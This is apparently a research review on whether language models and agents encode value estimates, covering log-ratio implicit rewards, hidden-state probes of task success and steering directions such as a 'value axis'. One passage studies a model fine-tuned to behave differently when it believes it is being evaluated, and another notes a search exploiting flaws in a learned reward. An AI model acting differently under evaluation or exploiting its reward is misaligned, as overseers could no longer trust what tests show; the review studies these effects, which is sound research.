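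Further information about the rewards can fix the level of V. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can recover the reward function up to a constant by watching agents pursue the same rewards under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. An option with a known payoff can also fix the level. Suppose an agent can hand its task to a person for a certain reward of 0.5, and the temperature is 0.1. If the agent continues with probability 0.88, the value of continuing is 0.5 + 0.1 × log(0.88/0.12), or about 0.7. Decisions about whether to stop can thus reveal more about V than decisions about how to continue.

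### Language models as Q-functions

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) applied the argument to language models in *From r to Q*. They studied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, without a separate reward model. They start from the premise that a model's logits, the scores it converts into token probabilities, have the same mathematical form as soft action values (Q-values). Any language model is therefore the optimal soft Q-function for some reward.

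The qualification "for some reward" matters because a network with random weights also outputs logits, so it too is optimal for some reward, though not one anybody would choose. The claim is informative only if the reward is one that training used. Rafailov and colleagues note that adding the same number to every logit changes the action values but not the policy, and they identify this freedom with the shaping potential.

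The result is stronger for plain text, where the next state is simply the old text plus the new token. The log-ratio then equals an undiscounted prediction error:

β log [π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)] = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If all the reward arrives at the end, adding up the log-ratios so far gives the change in value since the prompt. To get the current value, we only need to add the value of the prompt.

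Rafailov and colleagues tested whether the log-ratio assigns credit sensibly by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using preferences between whole summaries. They then put two errors into a summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The log-ratios picked out both errors, although the training data didn't mark individual words. This evidence is only a few examples. In a larger test, a search that kept the five most likely partial summaries at each step raised the win rate by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which suggests that the search had begun to exploit flaws in the learned reward.

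### Progress advantage

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts the argument to agents. When an agent calls a tool, it can't be sure what the tool will return, so the log-ratio no longer equals the reward plus the actual change in value. The paper therefore recovers the advantage, Q − V, instead of the reward. The log-ratio still equals the advantage at the optimum, because Q already averages over everything the environment might do.

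They call this quantity the progress advantage. They compute it by running the same transcript through the trained model and its reference and taking the difference between their log-probabilities. They don't need to know β, which only sets the scale. *AgentRM* (2025) had already used log-ratios to score agents' steps, but with a model trained for that purpose. Oh and colleagues use pairs of models that developers have already released.

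The progress advantage rates the agent's choices and excludes chance events, so despite its name, it does not track how a run is going. If a test fails unexpectedly, the agent's value drops, but the failure has no log-ratio because it is not one of the agent's actions.

In their main experiment, Oh and colleagues sampled eight runs per task on four benchmarks, covering function calls, online shopping, office-style tasks and airline customer service. They then used each scoring method to pick one of the eight runs. The table gives the average success rate in per cent.

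| How the run was chosen | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Single run without random sampling | 33.4 | 54.6 |
| Average of the eight runs | 33.1 | 54.7 |
| Best reward model tested (ThinkPRM-14B) | 33.6 | 54.9 |
| Progress advantage | 38.8 | 62.1 |
| Perfect choice among the eight | 45.4 | 67.5 |

The gains came mainly from shopping and airline service. Task difficulty cannot explain them, because the eight runs all attempt the same task. On function calls, the method only matched a single run without random sampling, and it did worse on the office-style tasks. In a guided search on math problems, Xu and colleagues found that a log-ratio score did worse on average than random choice.

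Oh and colleagues also used the score to predict whether a run would succeed. Across four models, its AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.87 on 50 airline tasks and between 0.66 and 0.72 on 114 retail tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a judge, averaged 0.64 on the airline tasks and 0.82 on the retail tasks. Each model attempted each task only once here, so differences in task difficulty may account for part of the result. The airline estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.96 for one model.

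Oh and colleagues combined the scores in a way that weakens the link to the theory. In theory, advantages should be added up, but they tried 25 combinations of sums, averages, minimums and similar operations and reported the best for each setting. For the airline tasks, the best combination took the highest token score in each step and averaged these scores over steps. With one fixed combination per application, the method still ranked first of eight at choosing runs. At predicting success, it came second to the Claude judge, and its average rank worsened from 1.6 to 3.75.

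Two further results suggest that the score is partly a general measure of quality. The reference model's log-probabilities alone reached an average AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.73 for the log-ratio, so much of the predictive information was available without comparing the two models. The log-ratio from the Gemma pair also predicted the success of Qwen3.5-9B's airline runs with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.72 for Qwen's own pair. Fifty runs are too few to tell which pair predicts better, but a score that transfers this well is probably not specific to one agent's chance of success.

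### Whether the premises hold

Oh and colleagues assume that public models are close to the optimum of their training objective. They concede that this is "barely falsifiable", because developers rarely publish the full details of training. There is some reason to doubt the assumption, because the optimal policy is extreme when β is small. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports a β of 0.1 for one open model, and *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists 0.01 for training a smaller one. Suppose the reward for success is 1, β is 0.01 and the reference model considers two tokens equally likely. If one token's action value is higher by 0.1, the optimal policy should prefer it by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A model can improve a great deal in training without coming close to such ratios.

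For plain text, the theory gives a direct check. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the log-ratios should add up to the same total for every correct answer to a given prompt, and to that total minus 1/β for every wrong answer. Wide variation within either group would show that the model is not at the assumed optimum.

Many training methods have no explicit KL penalty and instead rely on clipping, PPO's limit on the size of each update. Oh and colleagues argue that clipping has a similar effect. They prove that if every probability stays within a factor of 1 ± ε of the reference, the KL divergence is at most about ε²/2. But standard clipping compares the policy with the version that generated the latest batch of runs, not with the original reference. *WildTrace* (2026) trained an Olmo 3 model for 450 steps with clipping thresholds of 0.2 and 0.272. Over that many steps,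 small changes can add up to a large one.

Even a strict limit relative to the reference would not produce the required formula. The best policy within such a limit would raise the probability of every action above some value threshold by the full ε and lower the rest by the full ε. The log-ratio would then show only which side of the threshold an action was on, not its advantage.

The reference model matters too. For Olmo 3, Oh and colleagues used the DPO checkpoint that precedes reinforcement learning. For the Gemma and Qwen models they used the base model, so the log-ratio also reflects everything the model learned from instruction tuning. To measure how much a wrong reference matters, they trained a small model on two puzzle games. In Sokoban, where moves have predictable results, scoring with the true reference picked out a successful run in all 64 test cases, while scoring with a base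 model improved on random choice by only 4.1 percentage points. In FrozenLake, where an intended move works only 80% of the time, all the references gave similar gains but fell far short of a perfect choice, as one would expect of a score that doesn't account for chance.

Finally, the advantages relate to the rewards used in training, which may have little to do with the task at hand. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* used a recipe with two successive stages of reinforcement learning, one on math and instruction-following and the other on math alone. A log-ratio from such a model is not guaranteed to predict success at a task like changing an airline booking. If it does, that is an empirical finding about generalisation, not a consequence of the theorem.

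### Output probabilities and hidden states

Even if every premise held, the advantages would be implicit in the output probabilities of two models. The deployed agent has only its own weights, and the argument doesn't imply that it computes the reference model's probabilities or subtracts them from its own. It doesn't need V to choose an action either, since V is the same for every action and cancels out.

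*General agents contain world models* (2025) makes a parallel argument about predictions of the environment. It proves that if an agent can achieve a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals, an algorithm can recover an approximate model of the environment from the agent's policy. The paper calls this model "encoded in the agent's policy", but the proof shows only that an observer can extract it from the agent's choices, not that the agent's activations represent it.

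A reward computed from a language model's output probabilities can generalize much worse than one read from its hidden states. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of reward model from the same language models and data. One used the log-ratio as its reward, and the other applied a linear readout to the hidden state. Both learned to rank responses that agreed with a statement above responses that disagreed. The hidden-state version remained perfectly accurate when the responses were paraphrased. The log-ratio version's accuracy fell to about 2%, because training had raised the probability of particular words and the paraphrases used different ones.

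A log-ratio can also be accurate when the policy is poor, so accurate log-ratios are not evidence of a good policy. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Its log-ratios distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, but the model could not generate any correct routes.

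The argument from optimal policies partly supports the information reading. Under its assumptions, an observer with both models can recover advantages, but not the expected return that a full value estimate would provide. The argument does not support the estimate reading, because a policy can favour the right actions without separately evaluating them. It also does not support the critic reading, because it does not cover how the model would revise an estimate. Xu and colleagues present the argument as a reason to look for value in hidden states, not as proof that it is there.

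## Progress, task difficulty and the fate of a single run

A probe that predicts success from hidden states may be detecting the position in the text, the state of the work, or the difficulty of the task. The prediction test measures how much a probe improves forecasts based on position and difficulty.

### Position in the text

*Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) defines progress as the number of tokens written so far divided by the length of the finished reasoning trace. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard had three small reasoning models write one trace for each of about 25,000 mathematics questions and divided every trace into ten equal parts. They then used a linear probe to predict, from the hidden state at a single token, which tenth of the trace the token came from.

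Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The best probe, on a middle layer of Qwen3-4B, was right 36% of the time, with an average error of 1.1 tenths. On traces longer than 16,000 tokens, which were excluded from training, its accuracy fell to 21% and its average error rose to two tenths. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, accuracy on long traces was about 13%, barely better than guessing.

This drop would be expected if the probe recovers a token's absolute position and compares it with a typical length. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues caution that their labels can reflect position and expected length as well as progress in the reasoning. Length is easy to read from activations. In coding agents, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues recovered it from hidden states with an R² of up to 0.98.

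The same group also fine-tuned the models to write a progress percentage at intervals while they reasoned. The best version had a mean absolute error of 0.161 on mathematics, or about 16 percentage points. Estimating progress by dividing the current position by the dataset's mean trace length gives an error of about 0.24, which suggests that the reports reflect more than position. However, extrapolating each report from the previous one gives an error of 0.168, so each new report added little to the one before it.

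Chance accounts for only part of the remaining error. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues sampled eight continuations from each of 3,000 partly written traces. For the original Qwen3-4B, the progress values implied by these continuations differed from their mean by only 0.027 on average.

On logic and spatial puzzles, which were not in the training data, the fine-tuned model's error was 0.157. Dividing position by the median trace length for that type of puzzle gave a lower error, 0.061, but this baseline uses the lengths of finished traces, which a live predictor would not have. The puzzles also show that progress and value can differ widely. The model solved only 1.8% of them, so nearly every state had a value close to zero, but its progress estimates were about as accurate as on mathematics.

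Hidden states contain more information than position. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) describes probes that identify the kind of reasoning operation in a passage. A control classifier given only the passage's position in the trace did worse than the probes for every operation in all three models. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports probes for the final answer. In its example traces, their accuracy jumps at a particular point, which a signal that tracked only position would not produce.

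### The condition of the work

Silva and colleagues trained their probes on properties of the program an agent was editing. Two models attempted 1,231 tasks from SWE-Bench-Verified and SWE-Bench-Pro, up to ten times each. The researchers evaluated the program after every edit and applied the resulting labels to every token until the next edit. The table shows the AUROC of the best layer, with Verified first and Pro second.

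| Property of the current program | Laguna-XS.2 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| It parses or compiles | 0.57 / 0.78 | 0.59 / 0.74 |
| It passes the full test suite | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.83 / 0.83 |
| It fails fewer tests than at the start | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.81 / 0.84 |
| It fails a test that passed at the start | 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.72 / 0.79 |

Middle layers generally gave the best scores. Correctness probes trained on one benchmark still scored between 0.65 and 0.78 on the other without retraining. This is evidence that the probes did more than memorise details of particular projects, but hard tasks may look alike in both benchmarks.

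Silva and colleagues tested how far ahead the program's condition can be predicted from hidden states by training a separate probe for each horizon of k steps. When the probes predicted full correctness from Laguna's hidden states, AUROC fell from about 0.77 at k = 0 to 0.55 at k = 25 on Verified, and from 0.82 to 0.65 on Pro. Between 25 and 50 steps, it levelled off at about 0.52 on Verified and 0.60 on Pro.

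They interpret these scores as evidence that agents represent programs they have not yet written. There are two simpler explanations. First, programs often stay the same for many steps, since the median run had only two edits in 52 steps. If the agent makes no edit in the next ten steps, a probe that detects the code's current condition will also predict its condition ten steps later. The second explanation is task difficulty, which does not change during a run. On a task where most attempts fail, the code will probably be wrong now, in 25 steps and in 50, which could produce the plateau. A stricter test would use only cases in which an edit changed the label and compare attempts at the same task.

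### How difficulty enters the score

On the two programming tasks from Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, one solved nine times in ten and the other once, a predictor blind to the runs scored 0.90 overall but 0.50 within either task. Their general formula explains the gap:

A_pooled = w · A_within + (1 − w) · A_cross

A_within is the within-task AUROC, A_cross is the AUROC over all other pairs of a failed and a successful run, and w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task and model. In the example, both runs come from the same task in 18 of the 100 pairs, and the predictor ranks 81 of the other 82 pairs correctly. The pooled score is therefore 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988, or 0.90.

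With hundreds of tasks, w becomes tiny. It is 0.00068 for Laguna's runs on SWE-Bench-Verified in Silva and colleagues' dataset. If a probe improved from chance to perfect ranking within every task without improving across tasks, its pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.00034. In the many studies with just one attempt per problem, w is zero, and the pooled score cannot show whether a probe distinguishes good attempts from bad ones at the same problem.

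Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues computed both scores for 80,036 runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, with three Llama-3 models. The trajectory predictors in the table use features of the agent's visible behaviour, such as message lengths, error messages and repetition. The difficulty oracle uses no features of the run, only the failure rate for that task and model.

| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
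|---|---|---|
| Trajectory, first 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| Trajectory, first 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Trajectory, first 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| Trajectory, first 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Difficulty oracle | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The activations might contain information that visible behaviour doesn't show, so they also trained linear probes on hidden states from the Verified runs of both models. They cut each run after 1, 3, 5 or 10 turns, took the hidden state of the last token the agent had written, and used it to predict whether the run would succeed. The mean within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. Only one combination of layer and turn remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, with an AUROC of 0.551 for Qwen.

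A baseline with three length features (the token position, its logarithm and the number of turns) beat the best probe of Laguna's hidden states on the pooled score by 0.03 to 0.09 at every cut. The baseline's within-task AUROC was about 0.50, which is chance level. Probes could also identify the software project from the hidden states almost perfectly, with an AUROC of up to 1.00, which gives them another way to estimate the task's difficulty.

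These results rule out a strong early linear signal, but not a weak one. The 142 Laguna tasks with both outcomes were enough to exclude a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or higher, but not one of 0.53. The study also left out Laguna runs longer than 16,000 tokens to save memory, so the result may not extend to long runs.

The reanalysis doesn't contradict the 0.83 that Silva and colleagues report, because the two studies test different predictions. One is whether the code is correct at a given point in the run, and the other is the final outcome, predicted from the first ten turns. Neither study measured the within-task AUROC for current correctness. That measurement would also need to control for position, because code is more likely to pass its tests late in a run. A probe that read only position could therefore score above 0.5 across all the moments from attempts at one task.

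A value function should encode task difficulty, because the value of an agent's state before it has done anything is its success rate on the task. A probe that reads difficulty well may therefore have found an accurate estimate of the value at the start of a run, but this doesn't show that the estimate changes as the run goes well or badly.

### Attempts at the same problem

Work on mathematical reasoning suggests the same conclusion. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) reconstructed a published result in which a probe predicts from the first four tokens of a solution whether the answer will be right. It used 256 solutions to each of 128 problems, all by one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, the within-problem AUROC was 0.496, with a 95% interval of 0.466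 to 0.527. It stayed near chance at all ten positions tested, up to 512 tokens.

The pooled score fell to about 0.55 by the 32nd token. Bulut concludes that the probe had detected information from the prompt, which fades from the latest hidden states as the model writes. Difficulty alone can produce scores as high as any in this literature. For 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem (usually just one) predicted success with an AUROC of 0.873.

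A probe trained across problems might overlook differences between attempts, so Bulut also subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training. The within-problem AUROC then reached 0.556 at 32 tokens and stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 afterwards. Separate probes for each of the 22 problems found a strong early signal in three, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92. In two of these three, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning first. A probe can easily detect such failures, but they are a small share of the total.

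*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports the clearest positive result. It studies a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same layers four times on every token. Kirin applied a probe to the first 48 tokens of answers to synthetic logic questions, using only answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point. In 73 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time. If the pairs are independent, the uncertainty is about ten percentage points either way.

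This result is better than chance and cannot be due to difficulty, but it is narrow. The signal was strongest where the incorrect answer was going to state its conclusion first, so the probe may partly detect haste. The same test was inconclusive on school mathematics and on a second version of the model. A separate language model, fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens as text, did about as well as the probe. That is compatible with the information reading, since the text is the state, but it gives no reason to think the model had computed an estimate.

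### When there is something to predict

A within-task AUROC near 0.5 does not show that a model lacks a value estimate. If all attempts at a task have the same chance of success after five turns, even an exact value function cannot distinguish them. Suppose instead half the attempts have a value of 0.6 and the other half 0.4. A random success comes from the better half with probability 0.6, and a random failure comes from the worse half with the same probability. Counting ties as half, the exact values have an AUROC of 0.6. In general, if the better half has value p and the other half 1 − p, the best possible AUROC is p.

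Many failed attempts seem to become unrecoverable only late in the run. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* estimated the value of partly written mathematical solutions by sampling continuations. For many wrong solutions, almost no continuation succeeded, even from the start. Others began with a reasonable chance of success and lost it at some step, at a median of 70% of the way through for a 4-billion-parameter model and 75% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Before that step, there may be little sign of failure for a probe to detect.

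Estimates from sampled continuations also need to control for position in the solution. Bulut cut solutions at various points and let two small models continue for about 1,000 more tokens of reasoning. Success often rose sharply at some cut. This could reflect a breakthrough, or it could happen because a longer prefix leaves less to write, so the rest of the solution fits within the token limit. Bulut therefore compared each cut with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens. Only one of 178 combinations of problem and model had a prefix that clearly provided something a fresh attempt of moderate length could not.

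If information about a run's outcome arrives late, the within-task signal should grow during the run, and for some agents it does. Among 63,657 runs that all lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the rise in the SWE-agent table is not just the result of short runs dropping out. For a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, it stayed at about 0.50 through 20 turns. Across 17 models on another benchmark, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the outcomes of stronger models were harder to predict within tasks, with a correlation of −0.66 between capability and AUROC. AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and at or below chance for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways too, so capability may not be the cause.

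The choice of measuring point can exaggerate an early signal. Some studies test a predictor after 25% of a run, but that point depends on the run's final length, which is unknown until the run ends. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt one published monitor, it scored 0.630 at the 25% mark and 0.566 at a fixed turn with a similar amount of text. Final length alone scored 0.614. Information about final length could leak into any test of a progress signal that lines up runs by the share completed.

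How strong a signal must be also depends on its use. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget to test when it helps to stop attempts that look likely to fail. Their comparison policy already used difficulty estimates to choose the tasks with the best chance of success per token. They then added simulated monitors, setting the within-task AUROC each would have after five turns. On Laguna's tasks, stopping early increased the number of tasks solved only when this AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. Real early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

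In the two-group example, an AUROC of 0.84 would require half the attempts to have a value of at least 0.84 after five turns and the other half to have a value of 0.16 or less. Attempts at the same task may rarely separate that much so early, so even a better probe might not reach that AUROC. Estimates of task difficulty, however, were useful straight away. With a budget of 2 million tokens, the policy that chose tasks by their estimated difficulty and token use solved 162 of Qwen's tasks, while a policy that rotated through the tasks solved 53.

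The evidence suggests that internal progress signals partly pass the prediction test. Hidden states contain much information about difficulty, which is the value at the start of a run. They also contain information about the current condition of the work, though no one has yet shown how much of it remains when attempts at the same task are compared. Early signals only weakly predict whether a particular attempt will succeed, except on some problems and in some small models. The most informative experiment would probe hidden states late in long agent runs and compare attempts at the same task, but the within-task probes on coding agents stopped at the tenth turn.

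### From ranking to consistent values

AUROC ignores the scale of a forecast, so Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, propose a score that grades the forecast at every step of a run against the final outcome. On average, a forecaster gets the best score only by giving the true probability at each step. In their experiments, recalibrating the forecasts could change this score substantially while barely changing ranking measures.

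*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* comes closest to checking the values themselves. One probe was trained to predict success rates measured from sampled continuations. Its average absolute error per step was larger than that of always predicting zero. Zero is a hard baseline to beat here, because absolute error favors predicting the median and many of the measured rates were zero. Still, the result does not support treating this probe's outputs as values.

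A value function should rate a wrong solution that could still have been rescued near the end above one that could not. A more common kind of probe, trained on whether the final answer was right, usually did the opposite for the 8-billion-parameter model, rating the unrecoverable solution higher in 76% of comparisons. A probe with different labels and training, reading the same hidden states, rated the unrecoverable solution higher in only 40%. The ranking therefore depends on how researchers train the probe, and neither result shows which ranking the model itself uses, if any.

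None of the studies discussed here tests whether a probe's successive readings satisfy the Bellman equation. Of the three quantities in this section, position would fail such a test because it rises in every run. The probability that the current code is correct would usually fail too, because it starts near zero, while the bug is still there, and on average has to rise towards the agent's success rate.

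A constant estimate of difficulty would pass the simplest version of the test. If an agent solves a task nine times in ten, a signal fixed at 0.9 changes by +0.1 at the end of nine runs and by −0.9 at the end of the tenth, and these changes average to zero. It would fail a stricter version that checks whether earlier events predict the changes. If the agent had broken the program at step 20 of the failed run, an exact value function would have fallen then, whereas the constant signal falls only when the run ends. The public dataset from Silva and colleagues would suit this test because it has up to ten attempts at each task and an evaluation after every edit.

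## Directions that track whether things are going well

Some researchers compare a model's hidden states directly instead of training a probe to predict outcomes. They create situations in which a task is going well and others in which it is going badly, average the hidden states in each group, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction. They can then check how hidden states change along this direction in tasks they didn't use to construct it.

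In 2026, two groups used this method, and each found a direction that tracks how confident a model appears and can be used to change it. Either direction might represent expected success, which would make it close to a value estimate. It might instead represent confidence in an answer, or a general distinction between good and bad, which psychologists call valence.

### The value axis

Jiang and colleagues built their "value axis" for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, from a guessing game. The player must rewrite a paragraph to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a dash or mentioning a gemstone. The user replies only with +1 or −1. The player has up to five attempts at each paragraph, and the criterion stays the same throughout the game.

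Qwen did not play the game itself. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 300 games in Qwen's style, which let the researchers decide when the player would discover the criterion. They then recorded Qwen's hidden states as it processed the transcripts. For the axis they used the first paragraph after the discovery, in which the player states the criterion and satisfies it on the first attempt. At each layer, the axis is

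v = average over games of (mean of h after the criterion is met − mean of h before it is met)

where h is the hidden state at one token and both means cover the same paragraph. If the criterion is a dash and the player writes "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", the words after the dash count as high value and the words before it as low value. The reading for a new passage is the average cosine similarity between the axis and the hidden states of its tokens.

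Jiang and colleagues tested the axis on 25 criteria that they had not used to build it. At layers 21 and 22, it separated tokens before a criterion was met from tokens after it was met, with an AUROC above 0.95. They used layer 21 for most of their other experiments.

### What the contrast measures

For both the original 50 criteria and the 25 new ones, the "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph than the "before" tokens. A signal that only counted tokens would separate the two groups perfectly within any one paragraph, but less well across paragraphs. If all paragraphs have the same length and the player meets the criterion at a uniformly random point, relative position alone gives an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83. The high score shows that the axis generalises to new criteria, but it doesn't rule out that the axis partly measures position.

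A direct control for position would use the same paragraph in two games with different hidden criteria. A dash should raise the reading if the criterion is a dash, but not if it is a gemstone. Because only the goal differs, the comparison would also test whether the reading depends on the goal. Jiang and colleagues do not report such a comparison, though they caution that the way they built the axis may have introduced spurious components.

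Their later experiments give some indirect evidence that the reading depends on more than position, because they compare readings at similar positions in different texts. In one experiment, the reading falls shortly before the model corrects itself, which would not happen if it only rose with position.

The axis from this contrast may represent a completed step as much as expected success. The player can already apply the criterion when it starts the paragraph, so its chance of earning +1 is close to 1 before the dash appears. When the dash appears, the player meets the requirement, but an undiscounted value function would hardly change.

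The words associated with the axis are inconclusive evidence of what it represents. When Jiang and colleagues passed the axis directly through the model's output layer, the 30 most favoured tokens included Chinese expressions for "bonus points" and "figure out a way", which they describe as encouragement. But the top two tokens meant "other issues" and "omission", and the list also included "again" and "next time".

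They built a second direction, the "boundary axis", from a different contrast, and it behaved differently from the first. The contrast is between the paragraph in which the player first meets the criterion, before any positive feedback, and the next paragraph, after the feedback has confirmed the guess. The text meets the criterion in both, but the player can be sure of it only in the second. This contrast is arguably closer to a change in expected success, although the second paragraph also comes later in the game and follows a +1.

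### Confidence, backtracking and code

Jiang and colleagues had Qwen solve 455 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and then asked whether it thought its answer was correct. The reading was higher on the reply "yes" than on "no". When they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, the reading was higher on "no", so the axis does not simply respond to agreement. They also sampled the reply 100 times per problem and measured confidence as the share of "yes" replies. The average reading over the ten tokens before the reply separated confident cases from unconfident ones with an AUROC above 0.75. This experiment tests whether the axis predicts what the model will say about its answer, not whether the answer is right.

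They also generated 4,550 solutions to these problems, of which 1,584 contained at least one phrase such as "Wait" or "Actually". Readings were lower in those solutions than in the others at the same stage, and they dropped sharply just before the phrase. Hard problems may produce both lower readings and more corrections, so differences in difficulty could explain part of the overall gap, but not the drop, because it happens within a single solution.

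For code, the researchers compared correct solutions to 225 programming problems with corrupted versions of them. The correct versions generally had higher readings. The difference was largest when the researchers shuffled the lines, at 1.05 standard deviations, and next largest when they replaced variable names with single letters, at 0.69. Logical bugs and syntax errors had smaller effects. But renaming variables consistently does not stop a program from working, whereas a bug or syntax error usually does, so an estimate of whether the code will pass its tests should fall more for bugs and syntax errors than for renamed variables. The axis seems to respond partly to how well written the code looks, which would make sense if the model's implicit goal includes readable code.

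When Jiang and colleagues steered Qwen's hidden states towards high value, the model more often predicted that a partly finished solution would turn out correct, and it backtracked less. It also wrote shorter programs with fewer comments and type hints (labels that state what kind of data a variable holds). Steering towards low value had the opposite effects.

One would expect these effects if the model used the axis to decide whether to continue with its current approach, but also if the axis controlled how much certainty the model expresses. Measuring the accuracy of the steered solutions would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that relies on an estimate of its prospects should make worse decisions about when to change course if that estimate is wrong.

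### Training a preference for a word

The next experiment tested whether training changes what scores highly on the axis. Jiang and colleagues used DPO to make 50 versions of Qwen that each favoured one word, such as "accordion". Given a list of four or five items, the models chose their preferred word 27% of the time before training and 88% afterwards. The researchers then placed each item in turn in the model's reply and took its reading on the axis. The preferred word had the highest reading 21% of the time before training, which is about chance, and 36.2% afterwards. This percentage rose in 44 of the 50 models.

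Training therefore moved the axis in the expected direction, but it changed behaviour much more. The models picked the preferred word in almost nine out of ten trials, although that word ranked first on the axis in only slightly more than a third. A word evidently doesn't need to rank high on the axis for the models to pick it.

The change also affected unrelated work. When the models were asked to use the preferred word in function and variable names, they wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, much as they had when steered towards high value. Other words had little effect. For models trained to avoid a word, using that word had the opposite effect.

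Jiang and colleagues then steered an option where it appeared in the user's prompt, to see whether the original model would choose it more often. Steering along the value axis did not help. The selection rate peaked at about 38% with almost no steering and fell in both directions. Steering along the boundary axis raised the rate from 37.7% to 44.1%. In the ten models they checked, training similarly had little effect on the value axis in the prompt. It raised the share of trials in which the value axis ranked the preferred word first from 24.1% to 35.9% when the word was in the model's reply, but only from 19.3% to 20.2% when it was in the prompt.

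They conclude that the value axis tracks the assistant's confidence in what it is doing, while the boundary axis comes closer to tracking how good something is. The result counts against treating the value axis as a set of action values. It also contrasts with Gilg and colleagues' finding of a preference direction that strongly affected the choice between two tasks in a prompt.

This is not evidence against a state value, because an option listed in a prompt is not yet part of the model's own course of action. A stronger test would be to have the model consider two plans in its own reasoning, raise the value-axis reading while it considers one of them, and see which plan it adopts. So far, steering along the value axis has affected whether the model continues, but not which alternative it takes.

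### A model that recognises evaluations

Jiang and colleagues also built a value axis for Nemotron, a 49-billion-parameter model. Researchers had previously fine-tuned a version of it on invented documents about "Wood Labs", a company that evaluates AI systems, and trained it to write type hints only when it believes it is being evaluated. Jiang and colleagues gave the original and fine-tuned models coding questions with prompts that either mentioned Wood Labs or described ordinary deployment. Just before the reply, the fine-tuned model's readings on the axis were about 0.7 standard deviations higher with the Wood Labs prompts, while the original model's were about the same with both.

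They suggest that the model may associate evaluation with reward, or that evaluations may have clearer criteria for success. The fine-tuning documents may also have given the name Wood Labs favourable associations, in which case the shift would be weak evidence about the model's prospects on the coding question. The comparison with the original model rules out the prompt's wording alone as the cause, but it can't distinguish between these explanations.

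### The functional welfare axis

The second group started from reinforcement learning. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained several language models to navigate mazes made of emoji with no obvious good or bad associations. In one version, a ruler was the rewarded tile, a card index was the punished tile, and receipts marked the ordinary path. At each turn the model moved in one of four directions. Africa's replication, *functional-wellbeing*, lists the rewards as +20 for the rewarded tile, −10 for the punished tile and −0.1 for each ordinary step.

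After training, Han and colleagues averaged the hidden states for moves onto each type of tile. Their reward vector is the average for rewarded moves minus the average for all other moves, and their punishment vector is the same difference for punished moves. The two vectors point in nearly opposite directions. Han and colleagues interpret them as the two ends of one axis of "functional welfare", which they define as how well or badly things are going for the system relative to its goals. They make no claim about whether the system has experiences.

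The vectors point in opposite directions partly because of how they are computed, since each average is subtracted in computing the other vector. If the averages for the three types of move formed an equilateral triangle, with no special axis of good and bad, the cosine between the vectors would already be −0.5. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the training with one model and found that the lowest cosine at any layer fell from −0.57 before training to −0.95 after it. Han and colleagues also tried subtracting only the average for ordinary moves, which would give a cosine of +0.5 for an equilateral triangle. The vectors still pointed in opposite directions, which is much better evidence for a single axis.

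The result may depend on how well the model learns the task. In Africa's replication, the average cosine over the late layers was −0.86 for Qwen3-14B, which mastered the maze, and +0.09 for a Llama model that didn't. For Qwen3-4B it was −0.54, close to what the triangle would produce.

In their most important control, Han and colleagues swapped the emoji so that the formerly punished tile earned the reward. They found the same effects, so these come from the reward and not from an existing bias toward the ruler emoji.

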